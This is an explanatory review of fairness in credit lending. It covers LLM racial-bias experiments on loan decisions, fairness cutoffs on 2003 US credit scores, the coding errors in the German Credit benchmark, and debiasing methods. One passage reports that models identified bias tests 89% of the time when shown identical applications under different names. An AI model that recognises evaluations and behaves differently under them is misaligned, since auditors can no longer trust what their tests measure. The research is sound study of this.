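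The exception is *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which varied the neighbourhood. The researchers started with 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They copied each application but moved the home to a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region with a similar average income. Each file gave the area's percentage of minority residents as a number. Three of four small open models refused the originals significantly more often than the copies, by 4 to 12 percentage points on average. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic areas in New York.

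All three teams tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so one can see what happens when only the experiment changes:

| Cue to race | Financial information in the file | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | Credit score only | Rate 0.59 points higher for Black applicants |
| Race stated | Full profile | Rate 0.05 points higher |
| University | Credit score only | Rate 0.42 points higher |
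| University | Full profile | Rate 0.04 points higher |
| Name | Credit score, income, loan size and loan-to-value ratio | No approval gap |
| Share of minority residents | Income, loan size and both ratios, but no credit score | 12 points more refusals in minority areas |

The gaps were large when the file told the model little about the borrower's finances, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the missing credit scores may have inflated their results. The cues also carry different information, since a university can indicate religion and a name can indicate social class. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical study, cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed a model's answers in only partly overlapping ways. It also cites evidence that dialect alone can lead models to make racist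 decisions. None of the credit experiments above varied dialect, although a lender's chatbot would take customers' own writing as input.

### More recent models

The most recent tests found almost no gap in lending. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 on 12 invented credit files, each presented under 40 names. The models approved 56% of applications, with no significant difference by race or sex. On a 1-to-5 scale, they rated applications with typically Black names 0.045 points higher than those with typically White names, but the difference was not significant after correction for the study's 36 comparisons.

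The files came from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which asked four models to choose a price tier as well as make a decision. It also found no reliable gap in lending, and in hiring the few small effects went against White men. An early draft mistakenly reported a substantial disparity because the spread of scores across six groups was 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the reported disparity was noise.

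The approval gap between names seems to have shrunk from 1.3 points in GPT-4 Turbo to nothing detectable in the newer models. The comparison is loose because the files differ and 12 files is a small sample. The newer tests didn't state the applicant's race or the neighbourhood's make-up, the two cues that produced the large gaps, so they can't show whether newer models would ignore those cues too.

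Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can often identify bias tests. When they listed four identical applications under names associated with different races, the models ranked them equally and, when asked the purpose of the request, called it a bias test 89% of the time. When answering freely, the models never described an application shown on its own that way. Listing an applicant first improved their rank at least as much as any demographic cue did.

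### Telling the model not to discriminate

When Bowen and colleagues instructed GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap shrank by 60%. The instruction also lowered the rates quoted to White applicants by 0.11 points, so it changed more than the treatment of race. Instructing the model to comply with fair lending law instead removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

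Three such instructions had mixed effects on the small models that Agarwal and colleagues tested. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. An instruction to be fair and obey the law raised the gap for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from 4.1 to 6.8 points. These results may differ from Bowen and colleagues' partly because Agarwal and colleagues did not use the message format on which three of the four models were trained, an omission that can weaken instructions.

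The experiments also compared the reasons for refusal when a model refused both versions of an application. Llama 3.1 8B cited poor collateral more often in minority areas, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often there, although the file contained no credit history. Without an added instruction, the models gave "Other" as a reason significantly more often in minority areas than in White ones in 20 of 60 comparisons (four models, five states and three minority groups). When the models were told to be fair and obey the law, the number rose to 35. A refused applicant can't dispute or fix "Other", and US lenders must state specific reasons for a refusal.

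Cook and Kazinnik suspect that instructions hide bias rather than remove it. They instead added a correction to the model's internal calculations to counteract the effect of race. This cut the gap by a third on average and by up to 70%. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers.

### What lenders use language models for

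There is little evidence that lenders let LLMs decide on loans. Cook and Kazinnik write that this is not standard practice, and Tripathy and Buckmann note that LLMs usually predict default from tables of financial data less well than established models do. None of the ten banks in the ECB's workshops used generative AI for credit scoring. Agarwal and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, many of them for sorting documents, underwriting or risk scoring, but that figure covers all kinds of AI. Sexton (2026) reports in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* that US bank examiners now ask banks to map their use of AI in lending.

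The clearest evidence that lenders use large language models involves checking documents. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 47 of the questions that staff had asked a loan assistant already in service, such as which deposits count as large or whether payroll deposits match the employer on the form. The models answered using artificial bank statements. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81 out of 100, with partial credit for incomplete lists.

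The researchers also added a deposit from a named person to the statements and asked the models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 16% of deposits from people with English names and 74% of those from people with non-English names. GPT-5.5 flagged no deposits with English, Spanish or French names but 70% of those with names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. When the researchers spelled the same names in Latin letters, it flagged none, so it was reacting to the script. Keeping only the answers the models rated most confident cut the average gap between English and non-English names from 58 to 33 percentage points.

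Being flagged does not mean being refused a loan, and asking what "could be" foreign encourages cautious answers. But flagged applicants may have to explain their deposits, and incomplete or unverifiable paperwork was a common reason for the unexplained mortgage refusals that Bhutta and colleagues studied.

### Measuring the effect on real lending

Experiments that state the applicant's race can overstate the disparity in real lending, because lenders normally keep race out of the underwriting file. They can also understate it, because they compare files that are identical except for race, and a model may mishandle the differences between groups in income, credit history or paperwork that real files contain. These experiments also usually have the model make the lending decision, while a lender may use it only to check documents for an employee who decides.

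Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a lender that would approve 800 of each. The lender starts using a language model that flags deposits for 5% of A and 25% of B because of the senders' names. Staff ask the flagged applicants for documents, and one in ten gives up. The lender now approves 796 members of A and 780 of B. The model has created a gap of 1.6 percentage points in approval rates, yet an experiment that asked the same model to approve or refuse applications might find no bias.

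A better test would randomly assign incoming applications to staff with or without the tool, and keep the applicants' race in a separate file. This would compare the tool's effect against the lender's own staff judging similar applicants at the same time. Reliably detecting a 1.6-point gap in approvals would take about 20,000 applicants per group with the tool and as many without it, more than many lenders could supply. The gap in document requests, 5% against 25%, would be clear after a few hundred applications, so a lender should record each step of the process and the final decision. Running pairs of real files with the names swapped through the lender's own set-up could then show whether the names caused the difference. Vohra and Ravikiran also recommend planting a known disparity in such a test to check that it can find one.

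## Fair cutoffs on 2003 US credit scores, and their effects on borrowers

Repaying a loan usually raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting usually lowers it, so a lender's rules can widen or narrow the gap between two groups over time. Researchers measure this by comparing a group with itself at an earlier date. Several of the main studies use the same set of US credit scores from 2003, which computer scientists had already used to calculate how much different kinds of fair cutoff would cost a lender.

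### Scores and repayment by race

The data come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Since credit records don't include race, Federal Reserve staff matched 301,536 anonymous TransUnion records with the race that people had reported to the Social Security Administration. They had each person's record from June 2003 and December 2004, so they could see who fell behind on payments in between.

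The 2003 scores are TransRisk scores, a TransUnion product, though later papers often call them FICO scores. TransUnion designed TransRisk to predict serious trouble on a person's existing accounts, not on a new loan. About 20% of people in the sample had no score, mainly because they had too few active accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Federal Reserve reported average scores of 54.8 for Asian, 54.0 for non-Hispanic White, 38.2 for Hispanic and 25.6 for Black Americans.

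In every group, people with higher scores defaulted less often. At the same score, however, Black borrowers defaulted more often than others, while Asian borrowers and recent immigrants defaulted less often. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) calculated cutoffs from these data. Their cutoffs imply that 83% of Black borrowers repaid at a score of about 655, and that White borrowers reached the same rate at about 600, on TransRisk's usual scale of 300 to 850. Repaying here means not falling 90 days behind on any account for 18 months.

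The Federal Reserve also tested whether entries in credit records act as proxies for race. Its staff built their own scoring model and refitted it to people of a single race, among whom no variable can stand in for race. The scores hardly changed. However, the length of a person's credit history partly acted as a proxy for age.

### What each rule costs the lender

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity as a measure of fairness and tested it on these scores. They imagined a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of repaying, the repayment rate at a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans. One default cancels the profit from about 4.6 repaid loans (82/18). They found the most profitable cutoffs for this lender under each of five rules.

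| Rule | How the lender sets cutoffs | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Separately for each race, where 82% repay | 100% |
| One cutoff | The same score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | So that each group has the same approval rate among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | As above, and also the same approval rate among people who would default | 80.2% |
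| Demographic parity | So that each group has the same approval rate | 69.8% |

Because Black borrowers defaulted more often at a given score, a lender maximizing profit would set a higher cutoff for them. US law restricts lenders from using race in this way, but using one cutoff for everyone reduced this lender's profit by only 0.7%. Under that single cutoff, Black people who would repay still had a much harder time qualifying than White or Asian people who would. Demographic parity reversed the difference. Equal opportunity removed it and reduced profit by less than a quarter as much.

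Equalised odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity because the score predicts repayment better for White borrowers than for others. To equalise approval rates both among people who would repay and among people who would default, the lender has to be as inaccurate for every group as it is for the group the score predicts worst, which means approving some people at random.

Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity also gives lenders a reason to improve their models. With a single cutoff, a small group with inaccurate scores bears the harm from the errors, and the lender has little to gain from fixing them. Equal opportunity shifts more of that harm to the lender. Fang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Fu and co-authors that found the opposite for a different rule. In that paper, requiring equal impact across groups weakened firms' incentive to invest in accuracy and could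 leave everyone worse off, including the protected group.

The profit figures illustrate how the rules differ and are not estimates for a real lender. A person with a score of 620 had an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account, but about a 2% chance of defaulting on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues used the higher figure because it makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds easier to see.

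Hardt and colleagues also found that tests using only race, scores and outcomes cannot distinguish between some scores that most people would judge differently. One score might reflect race through a proxy, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, while another might reflect wealth, which differs by race and directly affects repayment. They constructed a case in which two such scores had exactly the same statistical relation to race and repayment.

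### Why the measures conflict

Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, and a model gives each applicant a high or a low score. In both groups, 90% of people with a high score and 40% of people with a low score would repay, so the score is calibrated. In group A, 80 people have a high score, so 72 + 8 = 80 people would repay. In group B, 40 people have a high score, so 36 + 24 = 60 would repay.

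The lender first approves everyone with the high score and nobody else. It then tries to achieve equal opportunity by also approving 45 of B's low scorers, chosen at random.

| | Group A | Group B, high scores only | Group B, with 45 low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80 | 40 | 85 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Approval rate among those who would default | 40% | 10% | 78% |
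| Default rate among the approved | 10% | 10% | 36% |

When the lender uses the same cutoff for groups A and B, approved borrowers in both are equally likely to repay, but the lender rejects 40% of the people in B who would repay and only 10% of those in A. Approving more applicants from B closes this gap, but the default rate among B's approved borrowers is then more than three times the rate among A's.

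A better model would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, which is about scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, derived an equation that applies equally well to loans:

f = r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × t

Here r is the share of a group that would repay, v is the share of approved applicants who repay, t is the approval rate among people who would repay, and f is the approval rate among people who would default. For A, this gives 4 × 0.111 × 0.9 = 0.40, as in the table. Suppose a better model let the lender approve 90% of B's repayers while 10% of the approved applicants in B defaulted. Then v and t would match A's, but f would be 1.5 × 0.111 × 0.9 = 0.15. Two groups with different values of r can't have the same v, t and f unless the lender approves no defaulters.

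Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cutoff. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals r, the share of the group that would repay. Let x be the average score of the group's repayers and y that of its defaulters. Then rx + (1 − r)y = r, so y = (1 − x) × r/(1 − r).

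In the example, repayers have an average score of 0.85 in group A and 0.70 in group B, while defaulters average 0.60 in A and 0.45 in B. Groups with different repayment rates can have the same x and the same y only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can't come close to meeting all three conditions unless prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' repayment rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are made, so it also applies to loan officers.

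### When a loan lowers a borrower's score

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how fair cutoffs affect borrowers after one round of lending. In its simulations, a borrower who repays gains 75 points, a borrower who defaults loses 150, and a refused applicant's score stays the same. If p is the chance of repayment, a borrower's expected change is 75p − 150(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. A borrower with a 0.7 chance of repaying gains 7.5 points on average, and one with a 0.6 chance loses 15.

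Lenders usually need better odds of repayment than that. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, and if it costs ten times as much, at 91%. A lender that only seeks profit therefore never lowers a group's average score in this model. But this result depends on a default hurting the lender more, relative to the gain from repayment, than it hurts the borrower's score. A lender that charged so much that a default cost it only 1.5 times the profit on a repaid loan would break even at 60%, and would make money on loans that lower borrowers' scores on average.

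An example shows how demographic parity can do harm. Suppose 900 people from group A and 100 from group B apply.

| Chance of repaying | Expected change in score | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +63.75 | 30% | 5% |
| 85% | +41.25 | 40% | 10% |
| 70% | +7.5 | 15% | 15% |
| 60% | −15 | 10% | 20% |
| 40% | −60 | 5% | 50% |

A profit-seeking lender approves everyone above its break-even point. Under demographic parity, it keeps that cutoff for group A and raises group B's approval rate to match. Group A is nine times larger, so turning away its good borrowers would cost the lender more than lending to group B's bad ones.

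| | A default costs 4 times the profit on a repaid loan | A default costs 10 times the profit |
|---|---|---|
| A's approval rate, both rules | 70% | 30% |
| B's approval rate, maximum profit | 15% | 5% |
| Change in B's average score, maximum profit | +7.3 | +3.2 |
| B's approval rate, demographic parity | 70% | 30% |
| Change in B's average score, demographic parity | −6.6 | +8.4 |

In the first case, the lender has to approve 20 members of B with a 40% chance of repaying and 20 with a 60% chance, and their losses outweigh everyone else's gains. In the second, the lender is so cautious that its profit-maximising cutoff excludes many people who would benefit from a loan. Demographic parity makes the lender approve them without approving anyone whose chance of repaying is below two-thirds.

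The gap between the groups also grows when the lender only seeks profit. In the first case, A's average score rises by 35.6 points, so the gap widens by 28 points under maximum profit and by 42 under demographic parity. B's average also rises under maximum profit, but by less than A's.

On the 2003 scores of Black and White borrowers, Liu and colleagues found that demographic parity lowered the average Black score when a default cost four times the profit on a repaid loan, but not when it cost ten times. Equal opportunity did not lower the average in either case. They show mathematically that equal opportunity can lower a disadvantaged group's average score, and that it can lead to fewer approvals for the group than the profit-maximizing cutoff. Approvals fall when most of the group's repayers have very high scores, so the profit-maximizing cutoff already approves a larger share of them than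 of the other group's repayers.

The harm from demographic parity also depends on the size of the group. Liu and colleagues assumed that Black borrowers were 18% of the two groups combined, whereas Valdrighi and colleagues put their share of the data at 12%. The lower figure would make the harm larger, because lending too much to a smaller group costs the lender less.

The case for fairness rules is stronger when a lender underestimates how likely a group is to repay, because more of the people it refuses would then benefit from a loan. The Federal Reserve's results suggest that credit scores in 2003 underestimated recent immigrants but not Black borrowers, at least on average.

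Liu and colleagues propose that a lender could instead choose the cutoff that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most without losing more than a set amount of profit. In the first case above, the lender would approve the 30% of B with at least a 70% chance of repayment. B's average would rise by 8.4 points, and the lender would lose 2.5% of its profit. Demographic parity costs the lender 23% of its profit and lowers B's average. To follow the proposal, a lender would need a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers and a separate cutoff for each group.

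### Lending to the same people again

Valdrighi and colleagues asked whether fairer cutoffs might pay for themselves when borrowers apply for another loan. They simulated 500,000 applicants drawn from the 2003 data and a lender that earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 5 on each default. Scores rose by 75 points after a repayment, fell by 150 after a default, and fell by 50 after a refusal. The lender then applied the same cutoffs to the new scores.

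Suppose the lender approves a borrower whose score is just below its break-even point. If the borrower repays, their score rises and they become a profitable customer, so the lender keeps most of the benefit of the improvement. If they default, their score usually falls below the cutoff, and the lender refuses them next time at no cost.

In the simulation, lowering the cutoff for Black applicants from about 655 to 580, with the White cutoff unchanged, reduced both their refusal rate and the lender's losses in the second round. The equivalent cutoff was about 620 when repayment added only 37.5 points and about 550 when it added 150. The 50-point penalty for refusal seems too large, since Liu and colleagues describe the real effect as small. The penalty doesn't explain these results, though, because refused applicants stay below the cutoff with or without it.

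The result depends on which fairness rule is used. These cutoffs came from a rule that helps the worst-off group without lowering anyone's approval rate. A rule that only equalised refusal rates also raised the White cutoff, to 700 in some cases. The lender then lost more on White applicants than it gained on Black ones, and it did best by giving fairness no weight.

The comparison counts only the second round, so it leaves out the lender's first-round losses on the extra loans. A small reduction in the cutoff would still be profitable, because people just below the break-even point cost the lender very little. For a reduction of 75 points, the first-round losses could exceed the later gains.

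Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender can do better by some measures because its borrowers do worse. They simulated an extreme case in which default lowers scores and nothing raises them. As the lender approved more Black applicants, their chances of repaying fell, but the lender's accuracy improved. Borrowers who had defaulted were now easy to refuse correctly, including some who would previously have counted as good applicants wrongly refused. A lender or regulator that tracked only accuracy would see an improvement and miss the harm to borrowers.

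Both studies contain little about what refused applicants do next, which is the subject of Fang and colleagues' work on masked inequality. When they trained models to narrow the gap in the effort that rejected women and men need to qualify, the usual fairness measures often improved too. The lender's risk-adjusted return on capital fell but remained positive. The effort calculation takes the lender's model as given, so it shows what would get an applicant approved, not whether they would then repay. The work also has no data on whether people reapply, so the plausible idea that a larger burden discourages them from trying again remains untested there.

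Other models cover more rounds. Valdrighi and colleagues cite research showing that a lender can meet a fairness rule in every round and still harm the disadvantaged group over time. They also cite Somerstep and co-authors (2024), who show that the conflict between fairness measures can disappear when decisions change the population. For example, if lending made the groups' repayment rates equal, a calibrated score could also have equal error rates.

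### How little comes from real lending

None of these studies observed a lender changing its cutoffs. They use repayment rates from people who already had credit accounts, which leaves out applicants whom lenders refused, and they assume how many points a borrower's score would change. Liu and colleagues modeled only one round of lending, partly because the wider economy might matter more than lending decisions over longer periods. A recession that reduced a borrower's chance of repaying from 0.7 to 0.6 would turn an expected gain of 7.5 credit score points into an expected loss of 15.

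Liu and colleagues may also overstate the harm, because they use the chance of default on any account as the chance of default on the new loan. By their formula, a borrower with a score of 620 and an 82% chance of repaying gains 34.5 points on average. With the 2% default rate that Hardt and colleagues give for a new loan, the gain would be 70.5 points. Lenders would then have to lend to people with much lower scores before loans did more harm than good. The true effect may lie in between, because a new loan can make it harder for a borrower to keep up with existing debts.

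Blattner and Nelson's study of mortgages made before bank exams comes closer to testing a lower cutoff. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, the extra minority borrowers, 6.9% of whom defaulted, would gain almost 60 points on average. So modestly lowering mortgage cutoffs probably wouldn't reduce minority borrowers' average score. The applicants whom demographic parity could harm have lower scores than these borrowers, and the exams provide no data on them.

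Credit scores also leave out much of how a loan affects people. A family that loses its home after a default is harmed far more than a 150-point drop in its score reflects, and someone who borrows to train for a better job may benefit far more than a 75-point gain reflects.

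## German Credit and the other benchmark datasets

Researchers usually test fairness methods on public records of real loans. Few lenders publish such records, so many studies reuse the same few files, and an error in one file affects many results. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, traced the data behind 558 articles on fairness in machine learning. German Credit was the most popular credit file, with 35 uses. It ranked third overall, behind a file on US incomes (118) and one on criminal defendants in Florida (81).

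### A thousand loans from the 1970s

German Credit describes 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. It gives 20 attributes for each loan, including its length and purpose, the borrower's age, job, savings and housing, and whether the borrower had a telephone line in their own name. It also records whether the borrower kept to the contract; 700 did and 300 did not. The dataset does not include applicants whom the bank refused.

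The file's 30% default rate is well above the bank's real rate, because the compilers deliberately included far more bad loans than a random sample would contain. This oversampling gives a model more defaults to learn from, but it also inflates the predicted risks. Suppose 5% of the bank's loans went bad. The odds of default in the file would then be about eight times the real odds, and a model trained on it would predict a 14% chance of default for a borrower whose true chance is 2%. The lender in the first loan example, which broke even at a 14.3% chance of default, would come close to refusing that person.

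Oversampling also changes the gaps between groups. If 4% of one group and 6% of another defaulted, the file would show about 25% and 34%, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 9. Oversampling doesn't affect how a model ranks borrowers, so AUC remains usable.

The costs of errors are also assumed. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) sets the cost of approving a bad borrower at five times that of refusing a good one. That implies refusing anyone with more than a 16.7% chance of default, but many studies use a 50% cutoff.

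### Single men among the women

The original German Credit release has "severe errors" in its coding, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019). In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping corrected the file and its code table, which explains what each value means. The corrected version is called South German Credit.

One error reversed the codes for foreign workers, so the old table implies that fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. The error doesn't change any model's predictions, because swapping two labels leaves the data the same, but anyone who used the old table to explain a model would have mistaken its treatment of Germans for its treatment of foreigners.

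The error about sex is more serious. The file combines sex and marital status in one field, and the old table wrongly assigned each code to one sex. Code 2 covers single men as well as divorced, separated or married women, so researchers cannot recover the borrowers' sex from this field. The old table listed only the women under that code, and it had no category for widows.

Researchers who split the German Credit data by sex count an unknown number of single men as women. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, counted 310 women and 690 men, and reported that 35.2% of the women and 27.7% of the men defaulted. Because some of the "women" are single men, the gap may reflect marital status or age. Even with correct labels, samples of this size would leave a margin of error of about 6 percentage points on a gap of 7.5.

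Random mislabelling would make gaps look smaller. If a share *a* of the people labelled women are men, and a share *b* of those labelled men are women, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* at 40% and *b* at 10%, a real gap of 20 points would appear as 10. But these labelling errors are systematic, so the field can show a gap between "women" and "men" even if sex makes no difference, for example if single people default more often than married people.

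The error has continued to appear since it was corrected. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) split the field into sex and marital status, and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) again sorted its codes into male and female. Fabris and colleagues consider experiments that extract sex from this file "noisy at best". Results about age are safer because the file records age directly.

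### The alternatives

| Dataset | Size | Date and country | Outcome recorded | Protected characteristics | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan card default | 30,000 customers | 2005, Taiwan | Missed payment (22%) | Sex, age, marital status | Existing customers, not applicants |
| Home Credit | 307,511 loans | Released 2018, country not stated | Late payment (8%) | Sex, age, marital status | Unknown place and period |
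| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 borrowers | Released 2011, country not stated | 90 days late within two years (7%) | Age | Only ten variables |
| Lending Club | Over 2 million loans | 2007–2018, US | Repaid or written off | None | No group to compare |
| Mortgage disclosure records (HMDA) | 17 million applications in 2019 | Every year, US | Lender's decision, and price if approved | Race, ethnicity, sex, age | No repayment, and no public credit scores |
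| Bank Account Fraud | Six files of 1 million applications | Eight months, year and country not stated | Fraud (about 1%) | Age | Artificial records of fraud, not default |

In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) tried to replace the older benchmark datasets. They started with real online applications for a bank account that came with a credit card, added noise to protect applicants' privacy, then trained a generative model to produce artificial applications with similar patterns. Lenders usually see outcomes only for people they accept, but this bank had screened out few applicants beforehand, so the data avoid much of that problem.

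In the basic version, 1.8% of applications from people over 50 are fraudulent, compared with 0.9% from younger people. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters prefer to impersonate older people because banks give them larger credit lines. They trained 100 gradient boosting models and set each to flag 5% of honest applicants. Among the most accurate models, honest applicants over 50 were more than three times as likely to be flagged as younger ones, although their age group's fraud rate was only twice as high. The models therefore amplified the difference in fraud rates.

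Each of the other five versions contains a deliberately added bias, such as a smaller group of older applicants or a fraud rate that differs between groups in the first six months but not in the last two. Researchers can therefore test a method against a known cause of disparity, which they cannot do with German Credit.

### Repayment or race, but rarely both

No file in the table records both race and repayment. US lenders generally record race only for mortgages, and the public mortgage records show the lender's decision but not repayment. Researchers who need both have to link separate databases, as Fuster and colleagues did, or guess race from names and addresses. The 2003 TransUnion scores are linked to both race and repayment, but only totals for each group are public, so nobody can train a new model on them.

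Studies of repayment on public data mostly examine age or sex. Studies of race use mortgage decisions instead, so the most accurate model is the one that best reproduces past lenders' decisions, including any prejudice in them. Equal opportunity also changes meaning in these studies, because researchers can calculate it only among applicants whom lenders approved, not among those who would repay.

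### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

A lender can try to reduce a disparity by changing the training data, the training itself, or the decisions that come out of a finished model. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) compared eight methods of all three kinds on seven datasets, including German Credit, Taiwan, Home Credit and Give Me Some Credit. The disadvantaged group in each dataset was borrowers under 25.

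Reweighing is an example of changing the data. Suppose 1,000 people borrowed, of whom 200 were under 25 and 900 repaid. If age and repayment were unrelated, 20% of the repayers, or 180, would be young. If only 160 young people repaid, the method multiplies each one's weight by 180/160, or 1.125, and halves the weight of each of the 40 young defaulters. It reweights older borrowers the same way. Both groups then repay 90% of the time in the weighted data, so the model can't learn that youth predicts default.

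The prejudice remover is a training method that minimises L + ηP instead of the prediction error L alone. P measures how much the predictions reveal about a borrower's group, and η sets the weight on P, so a lender can choose how much accuracy to give up. Reject-option adjustment does not change the model. For applicants near the cutoff, it approves the young and refuses the older ones.

The table gives average changes compared with an uncorrected model. The approval gap is the difference in approval rates between the groups. The error gap is the average of the difference in approval rates among people who repay and the difference among people who default.

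| Method | What it changes | Profit | Approval gap | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Data: weights of past borrowers | −23% | −66% | −61% |
| Disparate impact remover | Data: gives each variable a similar distribution in both groups | −11% | −5% | −5% |
| Prejudice remover | Training: penalty on group information | −4% | −12% | −9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training: penalty when a second model can guess the group | −14% | −9% | −3% |
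| Meta fair algorithm | Training: minimum ratio between the groups' results | −7% | +7% | +21% |
| Reject-option adjustment | Decisions near the cutoff | −31% | −75% | −75% |
| Equalised odds | Decisions: aims for equal error rates | −60% | −26% | +11% |
| Platt scaling | Scores: calibrates each group separately | −27% | +85% | +108% |

Three methods widened the error gap, including equalised odds, which is meant to close it. One possible reason is that equalised odds learns its cutoffs from the young borrowers in part of the training data, and young borrowers made up as little as 2% of a dataset. Cutoffs that equalise errors in a small sample may not do so for new applicants.

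Kozodoi and colleagues also looked for the best combinations of profit and fairness on each dataset. Bringing the error gap below 20 points cost 4.9% of profit on average, while eliminating it cost more than 35%. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level quite cheaply.

That level is lenient. The lender in the opening example would already meet it with an approval ratio of 0.70. Its approval gap is 19.4 points among people who would repay and 20 among those who would default, which gives an average error gap of 19.7 points. The 4.9% is probably too low as well, because Kozodoi and colleagues picked the best combinations after seeing the results on the test data, whereas a lender has to choose its model before it knows how new borrowers will behave.

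Their formula for the error gap also lets opposite errors cancel out. If a lender's rejection rate for repayers and its acceptance rate for defaulters are both 10 points higher in one group than in the other, the measured gap is zero. Noisy scores for applicants with thin credit files can produce this pattern. The formula may also explain why the approval gap and the error gap had a correlation of 0.95, because both combine the same two differences in approval rates, with different weights.

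The profit figures depend on the assumed costs. Kozodoi and colleagues assumed that a repaid loan earns 26.6% of its value and that a default loses 27.5% on average, so one default cancels about one repaid loan. Liu and colleagues assumed that a default costs four or ten times what a repaid loan earns. Under Kozodoi and colleagues' assumptions, a lender can roughly break even on a borrower with an even chance of repaying, although by Liu and colleagues' estimates such a loan lowers the borrower's score by 37.5 points on average. If defaults cost more, the profit lost to fairness constraints could be quite different.

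### A statistical test for unfairness

A gap between two groups in a small sample can arise by chance, so Hurlin and colleagues propose a formal test in place of rules of thumb such as the 0.80 approval ratio. The test calculates how many people in each group the lender would have approved if approval and group were unrelated. It then squares the differences between the actual and expected numbers, divides each square by the expected number, and adds up the results. A model fails if the total exceeds 3.84, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time.

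In the opening example, the lender approved 800 of 1,000 applicants in A and 560 of 1,000 in B. The expected numbers in each group are 680 approvals and 320 refusals, so the total is 2 × 120²/680 + 2 × 120²/320 = 132, which clearly fails the test. The same calculation, run on repayers only, tests equal opportunity.

The result depends heavily on sample size. With 25 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the total is 3.3, and the model passes despite an approval ratio of 0.70. With 1,000 in each group, approving 800 and 760 gives 4.7, and the model fails despite a ratio of 0.95. The test can show that a gap is probably real, but not whether it is large enough to matter.

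On German Credit, most models that used the faulty sex field as an input failed the fairness test. After Hurlin and colleagues removed the field, most passed, though a neural network still failed. A decision tree that had passed also failed when they slightly changed the range of settings that the training procedure searched. They then tried 891 sets of settings and found 33 trees that failed despite similar accuracy. At the 5% significance level, about 45 of 891 perfectly fair models would fail by chance, so these 33 failures are weaker evidence than they seem.

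Their second tool looks for variables that may have caused a failure. It sets one variable to the same value for every applicant, runs the unchanged model again and repeats the test. If any value turns a failure into a pass, the variable is a candidate cause. For the failing tree, it identified six of 14 variables: loan length, loan purpose, credit history, savings, current account status and telephone line.

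Treating everyone as having no telephone made the tree pass the test and lowered its AUC only from 0.839 to 0.833. Deleting a variable and retraining worked less well. The tree retrained without credit history still failed, and removing the current account lowered the AUC to 0.673.

These results show how the tool works, but not which variables disadvantaged women at the German bank, because the sex labels are wrong. Hurlin and colleagues also trained the models, found the fix and tested it on the same 1,000 loans. Their Taiwan experiment is better because it uses correct labels and separate data for training and testing. Most models passed, but one gradient boosting model failed. Giving every customer the same value for a previous payment fixed it and lowered the AUC from 0.770 to 0.767.

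### From refusal to approval

The masked inequality that Fang and colleagues measured is a gap in recourse, the changes that would turn a refusal into an approval. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) tested whether the usual corrections also equalise recourse, using four credit datasets and one on incomes, three types of model, and three corrections to the training data.

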